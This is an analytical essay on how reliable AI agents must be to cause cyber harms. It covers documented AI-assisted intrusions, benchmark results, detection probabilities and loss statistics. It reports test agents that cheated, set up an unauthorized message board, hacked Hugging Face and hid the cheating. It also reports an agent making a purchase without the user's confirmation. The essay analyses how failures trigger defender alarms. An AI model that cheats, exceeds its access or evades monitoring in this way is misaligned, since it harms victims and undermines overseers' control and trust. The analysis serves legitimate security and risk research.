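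Suppose such a job pays $8,000 a month and the worker has the same chance of keeping it each month. If that chance is 50%, he lasts two months on average and earns $16,000. At 90% he lasts ten months and earns $80,000, and at 98% he lasts 50 months and earns $400,000. A worker who soon gets fired may still cover the cost of his false identity, especially if he holds several jobs at once. But most of the money comes from doing the work consistently enough to keep the job, as it does for an honest contractor.

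Even so, this fraud does not quite require productive automation. A person can correct the agent's work before the manager sees it, and the employer suffers from any mistakes that remain. The job also doesn't have to last if wages are not the aim. KnowBe4's new employee began loading malicious software as soon as his company laptop arrived. The company's security team noticed and cut him off the same day, before anyone could judge his work.

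## Where attackers need reliability too

An intruder who only wants to break something has an easier job than a fraudster because he doesn't have to convince anyone. He also doesn't have to turn the break-in into money, which is where the FortiGate attacker apparently got stuck. His agent's mistakes may even help him, because a computer system works in only a few of its possible states, and careless changes to its settings will probably break it.

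Suppose an agent changes 20 settings, each change has a 90% chance of being right, and the system runs only if all 20 are right. The system will still run after about 12% of attempts. An administrator would count the other 88% as failures, but a saboteur would count them as successes, and would succeed even more often with a less reliable agent.

### A firewall nobody could reach

Something like this happened by accident at an Australian energy utility. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes the case, which Gambit Security reported in August 2026. A suspected ransomware criminal used Claude Code inside six organizations in late June. At the utility, the agent tried to change the firewall's settings and failed. It then downloaded the settings file, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable.

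The criminal presumably wanted the firewall to keep working and let him through. A ransomware gang needs the victim's network to run until it has copied the data and encrypted the files. An outage also draws the staff's attention to the device the intruder has tampered with. The mistake therefore damaged the utility and probably set back the attack. Help Net Security mentions no effect on customers' energy supply.

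An agent has to succeed at breaking in before its errors can cause this kind of damage. The attacker can't choose what breaks, and a company that keeps a copy of its old settings may be able to restore them quickly. An agent's errors are therefore little use for stopping a particular factory on a particular day, though they are enough for someone who only wants to cause trouble somewhere.

### Worthless reports in large numbers

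Some disruption doesn't require a break-in. Thousands of programs use curl, free software for transferring data, and a small group of developers maintains it. For several years the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports looked like nonsense written by AI, while only about 5% described a real flaw. Three or four people examined each report, often spending half an hour apiece and sometimes much longer. At that rate, 20 reports take at least 30 hours of work and contain about one real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad reports.

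Most of the senders probably wanted the money, so this was not a campaign against curl. By Stenberg's figures, about three-quarters of the reports were neither real flaws nor obvious AI nonsense, so AI was only part of the problem. But the case shows how little reliability such a campaign would need. A bounty hunter who submits only genuine flaws has to sort his agent's results first, but if he submits everything, the developers have to do the sorting, and a false report takes them as long to check as a true one.

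An attacker who wants to exhaust the developers only needs them to read his reports. Suppose each report costs him 10 cents and takes up two hours of the developers' time. For $100 he can use up 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's working time, without finding any flaws. A more plausible report takes longer to dismiss, so quality still helps him a little. The project can close the reporting channel or restrict who may use it, but then it also loses some of the people who report real flaws.

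### The right target at the right time

Governments usually want sabotage to do more than cause damage somewhere. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that an attacker wants speed, intensity and control from a cyber operation, but that these goals work against each other. Intensity means how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach, and control covers both the target's systems and the effects of the attack. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. If he reaches into more systems, more people may notice him, and if he takes care to limit the damage, the work takes longer and achieves less.

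Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia. Sandworm, a hacker group within Russian military intelligence, carried out the last four.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote |
| Power grid in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power; it was back within six hours |
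| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Power returned after 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Reached about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

The 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid shows how much one mistake can weaken an attack. Sandworm had spent a year longer on it than on the 2015 attack and had written software that could in theory have permanently damaged equipment. But the hackers had overlooked how the control system read network addresses, so their commands went to meaningless addresses. The operator switched to manual control, and most of Kyiv slept through the outage. As in Kremer's O-ring model, nearly all of the work was good, but one error took away most of its value.

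NotPetya took much less time and did far more damage. Sandworm hid it in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread by itself, even to the Russian state oil company Rosneft. According to Maschmeyer, the attack reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. The hackers had underestimated how far it would spread. The United States responded with sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers. Sandworm took twice as long over NotPetya's successor, BadRabbit, made its encryption reversible and spread it manually instead of automatically. BadRabbit had no measurable effect on Ukraine.

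Five operations by one country against another are a narrow basis for a general theory. Failures are also easy to fit to the theory afterwards, because a failed attack can be blamed on lack of control if it was quick and on lack of speed if it was slow. Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignored several key factors. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations for many purposes, but replied that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

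The two sides disagree about what states gain, which is separate from how much harm they do. Maschmeyer measures success by whether an operation advanced Russia's aims or shifted the balance of power. NotPetya only partly succeeded by that standard. Its economic damage shifted the balance in Russia's favour, but Ukraine kept its course towards the European Union. The attackers' lack of control made things worse for the companies that lost their data. An unreliable agent is good enough for an attacker who doesn't care where the damage falls, because he can give up control and keep speed and intensity.

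### An attempt on a water utility

AI agents might ease the trade-off by shortening the preparation. Before the 2015 attack, Sandworm had access to a system for operating the grid's equipment, but the group needed another 14 months to learn how to use it. If an agent could learn as much in a week, an attacker would gain speed without giving up intensity. But the attacker would keep control only if the agent understood the equipment correctly.

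A documented attempt in Mexico fell far short of that point. *AI in the Breach* (2026), by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, analyses an intrusion into the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, part of the same campaign as the break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious programs written by AI. In January 2026 the attacker entered the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the offices to the industrial systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems, but Claude recognized the server as valuable and looked for ways in.

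A single password protected the server's control page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, put together lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems by any other route.

Claude was good at the part of the attack that tolerates errors. It had to pick one promising server out of a network, and a wrong guess would have wasted a few minutes. It also kept repairing its own tools when they failed, and produced in hours what Dragos thinks would once have taken days or weeks. But then the attack depended on getting past one login. If the attacker wanted this particular water utility, he could not try 10,000 others and settle for the one with the weakest password.

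One failed attempt is weak evidence about what agents can do, since a weaker password might have let this agent in. Even then, the attacker would only have reached the point where Sandworm began its 14 months of study. Dragos says it has not seen AI give attackers any new ability to attack industrial equipment, and that the real cases it investigates do not include autonomous attacks that disrupt infrastructure. The company sells protection for such equipment, so a more alarming conclusion would have served its interests.

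### Thirty-two steps in a row

An attack that goes beyond the first weak login usually consists of many steps, and each depends on the ones before. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports how AI models performed on such an attack, a complete takeover of a simulated company network in 32 steps. The institute, which built the network, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

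If every step has the same success rate q and the steps are independent, a run succeeds with probability q^32. Three successes in ten then imply a q of about 96%. With so few runs the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even these extremes give a q of 92% and 99%. A small difference per step matters a great deal:

| Success rate per step | Complete runs | Runs needed for one success, on average |
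|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | about 1,260 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 1.4 |

For a long attack, an attacker needs much the same kind of agent as an employer does. The attacker can tolerate an agent that fails in seven runs out of ten, because ten runs would give a 97% chance of at least one success if runs were independent. But even to succeed that often, the agent has to get almost every step right. Getting each step right 80% of the time would be respectable in many tests, but an agent that did so would probably need more than a thousand runs.

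Some steps were harder than others, however. If q were a constant 96.3% and each run ended at its first failure, the model would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. Its seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18 steps, while the formula predicts about 12. The model evidently failed less often on the early steps than on the later ones, so 96% is a rough average over easy and hard steps.

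The figure also doesn't measure how often single actions failed, because the agent could retry a failed step. If it had five independent tries at each step, it would need to succeed in only about 48% of its tries to complete 96% of the steps. With one try per step, the same agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 13 billion runs. The attacker's tolerance for error within a run therefore depends on whether anyone stops him from trying again.

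The institute points out that the test network had no active defenders, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers that led to the equipment, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. Later models will probably do better, and the institute expected even this one to improve with a larger computing budget.

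### When mistakes set off alarms

Maschmeyer observes that a secret operation usually fails once the victim discovers it, because the victim can then delete the malicious software and repair the weakness. Lohn's caution about failures that alert the defender is therefore especially important for an intruder inside a network, since one noticed mistake may end the whole attack.

We can add this to the 32-step attack. Suppose the agent retries each step until it works, but every failed try has a probability a of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. If a try succeeds with probability s, the agent completes a step before an alarm with probability

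s / (s + (1 − s)a)

and the whole attack succeeds with the 32nd power of this. For two agents, one of which gets half of its tries right and the other nine in ten, the results are:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack (a) | Right half the time | Right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 73% | 97% |
| 5% | 21% | 84% |
| 10% | 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 49% |

If nobody is watching, both agents always succeed eventually, but the worse one takes longer. If one failure in ten ends the attack, the better agent succeeds about 15 times as often. To get this result, defenders only need to notice and act on a modest share of the intruder's mistakes, without having to block any single step.

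In the break-even formula, the risk of being noticed raises F. Suppose an attacker has spent $20,000 on getting into one company, and each failure inside has a 5% chance of getting him thrown out. That makes F $1,000. An action that costs $4 and could earn $5,000 then has to succeed more than 17% of the time, compared with 0.08% if failures were free.

Hardened targets are much harder for an unreliable agent, partly because patches and strong logins reduce the success rate of each try, and monitoring makes each failure more damaging to the attacker. An attacker who picks the weakest of 10,000 systems usually avoids both problems, because an owner who keeps a common password probably isn't reading the logs either.

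Agents can also give an attack away without failing at any task, for example by labeling their work clearly, as good programmers do. Help Net Security reports that in the cases Gambit investigated, some AI-assisted activity left descriptions of the reconnaissance in victims' systems, along with labels that could have revealed the attack. But detection doesn't stop an attack if the victim ignores it. All the Ukrainian power companies that Sandworm hit in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and none acted on it. Maschmeyer attributes the attackers' continued access mainly to luck.

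How long an attacker must stay hidden depends on the goal. Someone who floods a project with bad reports doesn't need to hide. A ransomware gang has to hide for days or weeks, until it has encrypted the files and announces itself. A spy may need to hide for years. Stuxnet, the virus used to attack Iran's uranium centrifuges, took about five years to develop, and experts discovered it in 2010 because it had spread beyond its target.

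### Attackers against defenders

If attackers also need reliability, they should lose much of their advantage when they can neither choose the target nor keep trying. An experiment that set AI agents against each other comes close to these conditions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical computers with the same weaknesses. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's computer and another to protect its own. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

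The attackers got into the opposing computer in 13 of 46 cases (28.3%). The defenders repaired at least one weakness in 25 cases (54.3%), a significantly higher rate, but counting any repair as a success is generous to the defenders. When Balassone and colleagues also required the computer's services to stay fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. When they further required that no attacker got in, it fell to 15.2%. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

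Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI naturally favours attackers. It counts against a simple version of that view, since the attackers failed in more than 70% of cases even though every computer had weaknesses. Fewer attackers also succeeded at each further stage. Of the 13 that got in, six captured the first of two hidden files that served as proof of success, and only one gained full control.

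The contests' rules excluded repeated attempts and the choice of a weaker target. Each attacker had 15 minutes against one opponent. At a 28.3% success rate, four independent attempts of that length would have given an attacker a 74% chance of getting in. Under different rules, an attacker could also have moved to another computer if the first proved difficult. The defenders had the advantage of full access to their own computers from the start, while the attackers began with only a network address.

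With only 46 cases per side, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large one. The attackers' success rate could plausibly have been 22 percentage points above the defenders' stricter rate, or 14 points below it. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested. People also had to intervene when the agents got stuck, and newer models might change the result for either side.

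In 14 of the 25 cases where a defending agent repaired a weakness, the computer's services did not stay fully available. These agents often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, including those for remote access. This resembles what happened to the Australian firewall, except that here the agent was working for the owner.

### A harmful aim that works like production

Some harmful projects resemble paid work so closely that most of the attacker's advantages disappear. In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a chain of laboratory tasks that could also serve a harmful purpose. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole chain, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

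A failed attempt in a laboratory, unlike one on a website, can use up days and materials, and a person may not notice an early mistake until much later. Each stage also has to succeed using what the previous stage produced. A novice with a 55% chance of completing each of five steps will complete all five about 5% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% per step increases that to only about 8%.

For the same reason, the trial can't show that AI was no help. With so few people finishing in either group, AI could have raised the completion rate by five or six percentage points and the trial might still have missed it. The group with AI did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant. Better models might turn small gains at each step into a noticeable gain for the whole chain, as the 32-step attack suggests. Because the trial tested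 beginners, its result also may not apply to people who already know how to do the work and want help with one difficult step.

### Which harms need a reliable agent

How much reliability an attacker needs depends mainly on whether they can retry, whether they can choose an easier target, how long they must avoid notice and how precise the result must be. The table lists the harms discussed so far, roughly from those an unreliable agent can cause to those that require a reliable one. The ratings are judgements, and individual cases may differ. NotPetya, for example, needed considerable care before its release but almost none afterwards.

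| Harm | Retries allowed | Choice of target | Need for stealth | Need for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a project with worthless reports | Almost unlimited | Any open channel | None | Almost none |
| Mass phishing | Very many | Free | Little | Low |
| Data theft from weakly protected systems | Many | Free | Until the data is out | Low |
| Destroying data indiscriminately | Several, until defenders close the weakness | Wide, but hard to limit | Until release | Low |
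| Ransomware with a working key | Many, but few inside one victim | Free | Until the files are encrypted | Moderate; high for the key |
| Long romance or investment fraud | Many at the start, few at the end | Free at the start | Until the victim has paid | Low at first, high when asking for money |
| Long-term espionage against one organization | Few | Fixed | High for months or years | High |
| Sabotage of chosen equipment at a chosen time | Few | Fixed | High until the attack | Very high |
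| Harm that requires laboratory production | Slow and expensive | Matters little during production | High | Very high at every step |

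## Whether crude attacks have raised total harm

If unreliable agents make cheap attacks profitable, attacks will probably increase and losses may too, but neither is certain. A gang may use agents to do work it once did by hand and attack the same number of companies at a lower cost. Extra break-ins also bring in nothing if victims refuse to pay. We therefore need separate evidence about attacks, victims and money.

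### What a count of reports measures

On 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents*, an index kept by the security writer Daniel Miessler, listed 289 attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers had used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

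AI's role in the attacks also grew. None of the 27 reports from 2024 describe AI doing the attack work itself, compared with 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. In 197 of the 289 total cases, AI only assisted a person.

The index grades 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110, a credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as coding style, and in 33 the evidence is thin. For 201 cases there is only one independent publisher. That publisher may be well placed to know, as Anthropic is when it reads its own logs, but nobody else has confirmed the account.

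The number of reports is the number of attacks times the share that somebody notices and writes up. If criminals carried out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years, and publishers described 8% of them in the first year and 18% in the second, reports would rise from 80 to 180 with no increase in attacks. The share has probably risen, since AI companies now publish reports on misuse and investigators know what traces to look for. It could later fall if AI becomes so common that people stop mentioning it. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says he has definitely missed some cases and got others wrong.

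The index also counts each operation once, whatever its size, so the $25 million Arup fraud and the failed call to Ferrari have equal weight. Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of losses.

### CrowdStrike's figures on agents

Security companies see attacks that never become public. One of them, CrowdStrike, found 89% more AI-enabled attacks than a year earlier, according to TechBriefly's *CrowdStrike AI-enabled cyberattacks surge 89% in one year* (2026). Miessler's record nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the two sources disagree considerably about how fast such attacks are growing.

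CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that detection leads triggered by AI agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of leads triggered by people. This figure compares two growth rates, so it does not mean that attacks by agents rose 2.5-fold. If leads triggered by people grew by 10%, for example, leads triggered by agents grew by 25%.

A lead is also only something suspicious that CrowdStrike wants to examine further. ASIS International (2026) reports that CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 warnings a year, or about one warning for every 140,000 leads. A company's own coding agent can presumably trigger a lead too, and companies are using more of these agents.

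CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that the company had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days, more than in the whole year before. The increase could mean that many groups have recently adopted agents, or that CrowdStrike has become better at recognizing groups that use them. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks these adversaries made or how many worked.

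CrowdStrike sells protection against these attackers. CrowdStrike (2026) says its threat report uses proprietary data from July 2025 to June 2026, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said every attacker now has "nation-state capabilities", at the event where the company launched a system to counter autonomous threats. The FortiGate attacker gave up on networks with basic protections, which doesn't fit that description well.

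### What victims told the FBI

People and companies reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The number of complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*) to 1,008,597.

The report's AI category includes 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of all losses). The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

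A complaint belongs to the category if the information in it refers to AI, so the category can include fraud that didn't use AI and miss fraud that did. A victim who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" could count even if a person wrote every message. If a victim spent weeks chatting with a language model without realizing it, the complaint would not count unless AI came up in it some other way. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realize how far AI may be involved.

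Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million. This also explains why the average loss is so high in complaints that mention AI, at about $40,000 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

The category is least informative about ransomware. Only 16 ransomware complaints mention AI, and their reported losses are zero. A company that finds its files encrypted usually can't tell whether a model helped write the program. The FBI's total for ransomware, $32 million, also greatly understates the harm, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

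Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses, that would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in 2025. AI's true contribution could be larger, since many victims can't recognize it. But losses were already rising quickly before chatbots were common. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 21%, 33% and 26% in the three years after. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest of the five, so whether growth appears to have sped up depends on whether it is measured in dollars or percentages.

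### More ransomware victims, but not more ransom

Ransomware allows a better test because cryptocurrency payments leave public traces, which the research company Chainalysis follows. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's finding that claimed attacks grew by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million for 2024. It expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it finds more payments, just as the 2024 total rose from an initial $813 million.

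Ransom income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%, or by a third if the total reaches $900 million. Gangs might keep attacking for less income because agents have made each attack cheaper. But the same figures would result if more gangs were competing for the same victims. Gangs publish victims' names mainly to pressure those who haven't paid, so a drop in payments may itself increase the number of claimed attacks.

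The share of victims who pay began falling well before criminals had agents. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. Coveware, which helps victims of extortion, has much lower rates for its own clients, but they fell too. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* puts Coveware's rate at 20% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with a range of 25% to 35% over 2024 and 2025.

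The newest figures continue the pattern. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256 organizations that gangs named as victims in the first half of 2026, up 32%. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid fell to another record low in the second quarter. When the criminals had only stolen data, 15% paid. One reason is that victims have learned not to trust promises to delete stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have destroyed.

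Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that the average payment nevertheless rose from $680,081 to $1.88 million in a single quarter, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments raised the average. Many came from law firms deceived by a group called Silent Ransom, whose members phoned staff pretending to be IT support and sometimes walked into the office. These attacks are nearly the opposite of crude automated ones, because they require a person who can stay convincing in front of the victim and who may be arrested if the attempt fails.

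Wide, shallow campaigns have done worse. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that a criminal who reaches hundreds of victims through one software flaw can no longer expect hundreds of payments. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims but would again require a working key. There is little sign so far of the $500 ransoms that Zugec expects from cheap AI attacks, although Coveware's data might miss them because victims of such small demands would be unlikely to hire the firm.

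The main measures moved as follows:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AI-assisted attacks (*AI Hacking Incidents*) | 2026 to 17 November, against all of 2025 | 80 to 177 |
| Complaints to the FBI | 2025 | +17% |
| Losses reported to the FBI | 2025 | +26% |
| Claimed ransomware attacks (The Record) | 2025 | +50% |
| Ransom payments (Computing) | 2025 | −8%, perhaps +1% after revision |
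| Named ransomware victims (Flashpoint) | First half of 2026 | +32% |

Attacks and victims both increased, but ransom income did not. Fraud losses did rise, which fits the idea that a fraud succeeds once the victim believes it, while an extortionist must still persuade a victim to pay who knows they are dealing with a criminal.

Victims' losses can also rise while criminals' earnings fall. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers whose organizations had been hit, found that median demands and payments fell while the average cost of recovery rose. A company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

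### Whether attackers have really adopted AI

Sceptics doubt that AI has changed crime much. In October 2026 Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that attackers still use "easy, reliable paths" through weaknesses that have existed for years. He also said that state hackers' experiments with AI remain far behind what the best human hackers can do. If old methods work, criminals have little reason to switch to an AI agent that makes up passwords.

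The tools used for hacking provide some support for this. Miessler also tracks 154 open-source programs for running AI agents in hacking. He found 14 of them in real attacks and tied seven to confirmed breaches. Enthusiasts and researchers evidently build far more of these programs than criminals are known to use, though criminals have good reason to hide what they use.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) responds to the sceptical view that criminals will be reluctant to rely on costly, failure-prone tools because attacks require stealth and discipline. Zhuo and colleagues argue that many successful techniques, including phishing kits and software for exploiting known flaws, were unreliable at first and still made money at scale. They also argue that adoption tends to follow quickly once automation lowers costs enough. An agent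 doesn't have to replace the hacker, because automating just the search for weak systems can change which attacks are profitable.

The reply is plausible, but it includes no figures on how often the early tools failed or how much they earned. Its examples also come from tools that succeeded, while other unreliable tools presumably never made money and are now largely forgotten. The argument also depends on criminals being able to turn access into money as cheaply as they get it, and the ransom figures seem to give little support for that. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build attacking agents, a proposal that is more urgent if criminals are certain to adopt them.

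Butts's remark is largely compatible with this reply. An unreliable agent can succeed on an easy path, as the FortiGate attacker did with common passwords. Butts also said that AI helps attackers increase the speed and scale of ransomware attacks once they are inside. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many attacks would not have happened without AI.

### Small enough to disappear in the totals

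National loss totals are poorly suited to showing whether crude attacks have raised total harm. If each of the 100 break-ins in the Cairn campaign eventually cost its victim $50,000, the total would be $5 million. That is a thousand times what the hacker spent on tokens, but only 0.02% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Two hundred such campaigns would cost victims $1 billion, or about 5% of those losses. Growth in the FBI's total has varied by 12 percentage points over the past three years, so even 200 campaigns could be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

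These totals omit much of the harm from crude attacks. No ransom series counts a victim who lost files to Sicarii but paid nothing, or includes the cost of the theft of citizen records from Mexican agencies.

Estimating AI's share of the losses requires knowing what the attacker used and how much the victim lost. Researchers who find a hacker's logs can see which tools were used but can rarely establish the losses. The FBI has loss figures from victims who file complaints, but it depends on them to mention AI. Even someone with both kinds of information would still have to determine whether the same criminal would have robbed the same victim without an AI agent.

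## What slow automation says about danger

Loss figures can't show how dangerous AI agents have become, and employment figures may not either. One argument is that AI cannot be very dangerous because it has replaced few workers. This argument has some force. Firms would save a great deal of money if agents could do their employees' jobs, and an agent that fails at five out of six freelance projects doesn't look capable of bringing down a power grid.

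The argument treats slow automation as evidence about what AI systems can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier slow automation would be if the systems could not do a given harm than if they could. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that today's systems can and can't commit a certain kind of theft. If they can't, she expects to see little automation with a probability of 95%. If they can, she still expects little automation with a probability of 80%, because the theft takes far less reliability than a job does. (All these numbers are invented.) Once she learns that there is indeed little automation, the probability that the systems can commit the theft becomes

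(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

which is only four points lower than before. Now take a harm that requires an agent as reliable as a good employee. If such an agent existed, it would probably have replaced many workers already, so little automation would be only 20% likely. With 0.20 in place of 0.80, the probability falls to 17%.

The same observation moves other starting beliefs as follows:

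| Belief beforehand that AI can do the harm | Afterwards, if the harm tolerates failures | Afterwards, if it needs a worker's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 46% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 65% |

Slow automation is therefore weak evidence that AI poses little risk of theft from poorly protected websites. It is much stronger evidence that AI poses little risk of long, precise operations, such as sabotaging specific equipment at a set time. Anyone who cites slow automation to show that AI is harmless needs to specify which harm they mean.

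Even the stronger result depends on why firms automate slowly. If lawyers, old software and habit would hold most firms back even with an excellent agent, the chance of seeing little automation might be 60% instead of 20%. Belief would then fall only from 50% to 39%. Employment figures provide almost no evidence about a model that came out last month, because no firm could have reorganized around it yet.

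If ten industries have automated little because all ten are waiting for the same improvement in reliability, together they provide hardly any more evidence than one. Treating each industry as separate evidence would count the same evidence several times, and would mistakenly lower the first person's belief in the theft from 50% to about 15%.

Direct evidence of what agents can do matters more than employment figures. Agents have broken into companies' websites, so slow automation is no reason to doubt that they can. The figures are mainly useful for judging whether agents could cause harms that nobody has yet seen them cause.

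### Which obstacles stop whom

The 80% and the 20% stand for whether the obstacles that slow automation at work also slow an attacker. The answer differs between a thief, a saboteur and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each obstacle hinders each of them.

| Obstacle at work | Thief | Saboteur | Misaligned AI |
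|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Little, if he can retry and switch targets | Little for damage anywhere, a lot for a chosen target | A lot, if one noticed failure gets it shut down |
| Cost of checking | Little, since he checks only reported successes | Little, since an outage is obvious | Varies; it may act for days on a false belief |
| Liability | Little, if the police can't reach him | Little for a criminal, more for a state that fears retaliation | None directly, but its developer has reason to stop it |
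| Integration | Little, since he needs only one way in | A lot for industrial equipment | Little where users have already given it access |
| Missing context | Little against a weak password | A lot for a precise effect | Often less than for an outsider |
| Regulation | None | None | Only through its developer and users |
| Long tasks | Little for a quick theft | A lot for a planned operation | A lot for anything it has to keep up |

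Most of the obstacles to productive automation don't apply to a thief. Regulation is the clearest example, because it can require far more reliability than a thief needs. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent could have an error rate millions of times higher than that and still make money for a thief.

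A saboteur with a particular target faces nearly the same difficulties as an employer, except that he can ignore the law. So slow automation should reassure us more about him than about the thief.

Unlike an outside attacker, a misaligned AI may already be inside a firm's systems. When a firm gives an agent access to its records, email and payments, the firm does the integration work that an attacker would have to do secretly. Rabanser and colleagues cite a small example in which a user let OpenAI's agent Operator shop for them, and it made a purchase without getting the user's required confirmation.

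Slow automation can make AI less dangerous even when it isn't much evidence that AI is incapable. A firm that doesn't give its AI agent access to the payment system is safer whether or not the agent is competent. But this protection ends when the firm grants access, and it doesn't apply to agents that other people run.

Unlike independent thieves, the copies of a misaligned AI all come from one developer, which can often switch them off together. But whatever leads one copy to exceed its instructions may well affect the others.

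### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing it. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI.

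The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes (closed-off computer environments). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attackers ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one.

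The agents divided up research, shared what they learned and kept going for days, which is much more than making a lucky guess at a password. One agent took over the work of another that had a smaller budget, then ran a significant part of the effort to disguise the cheating.

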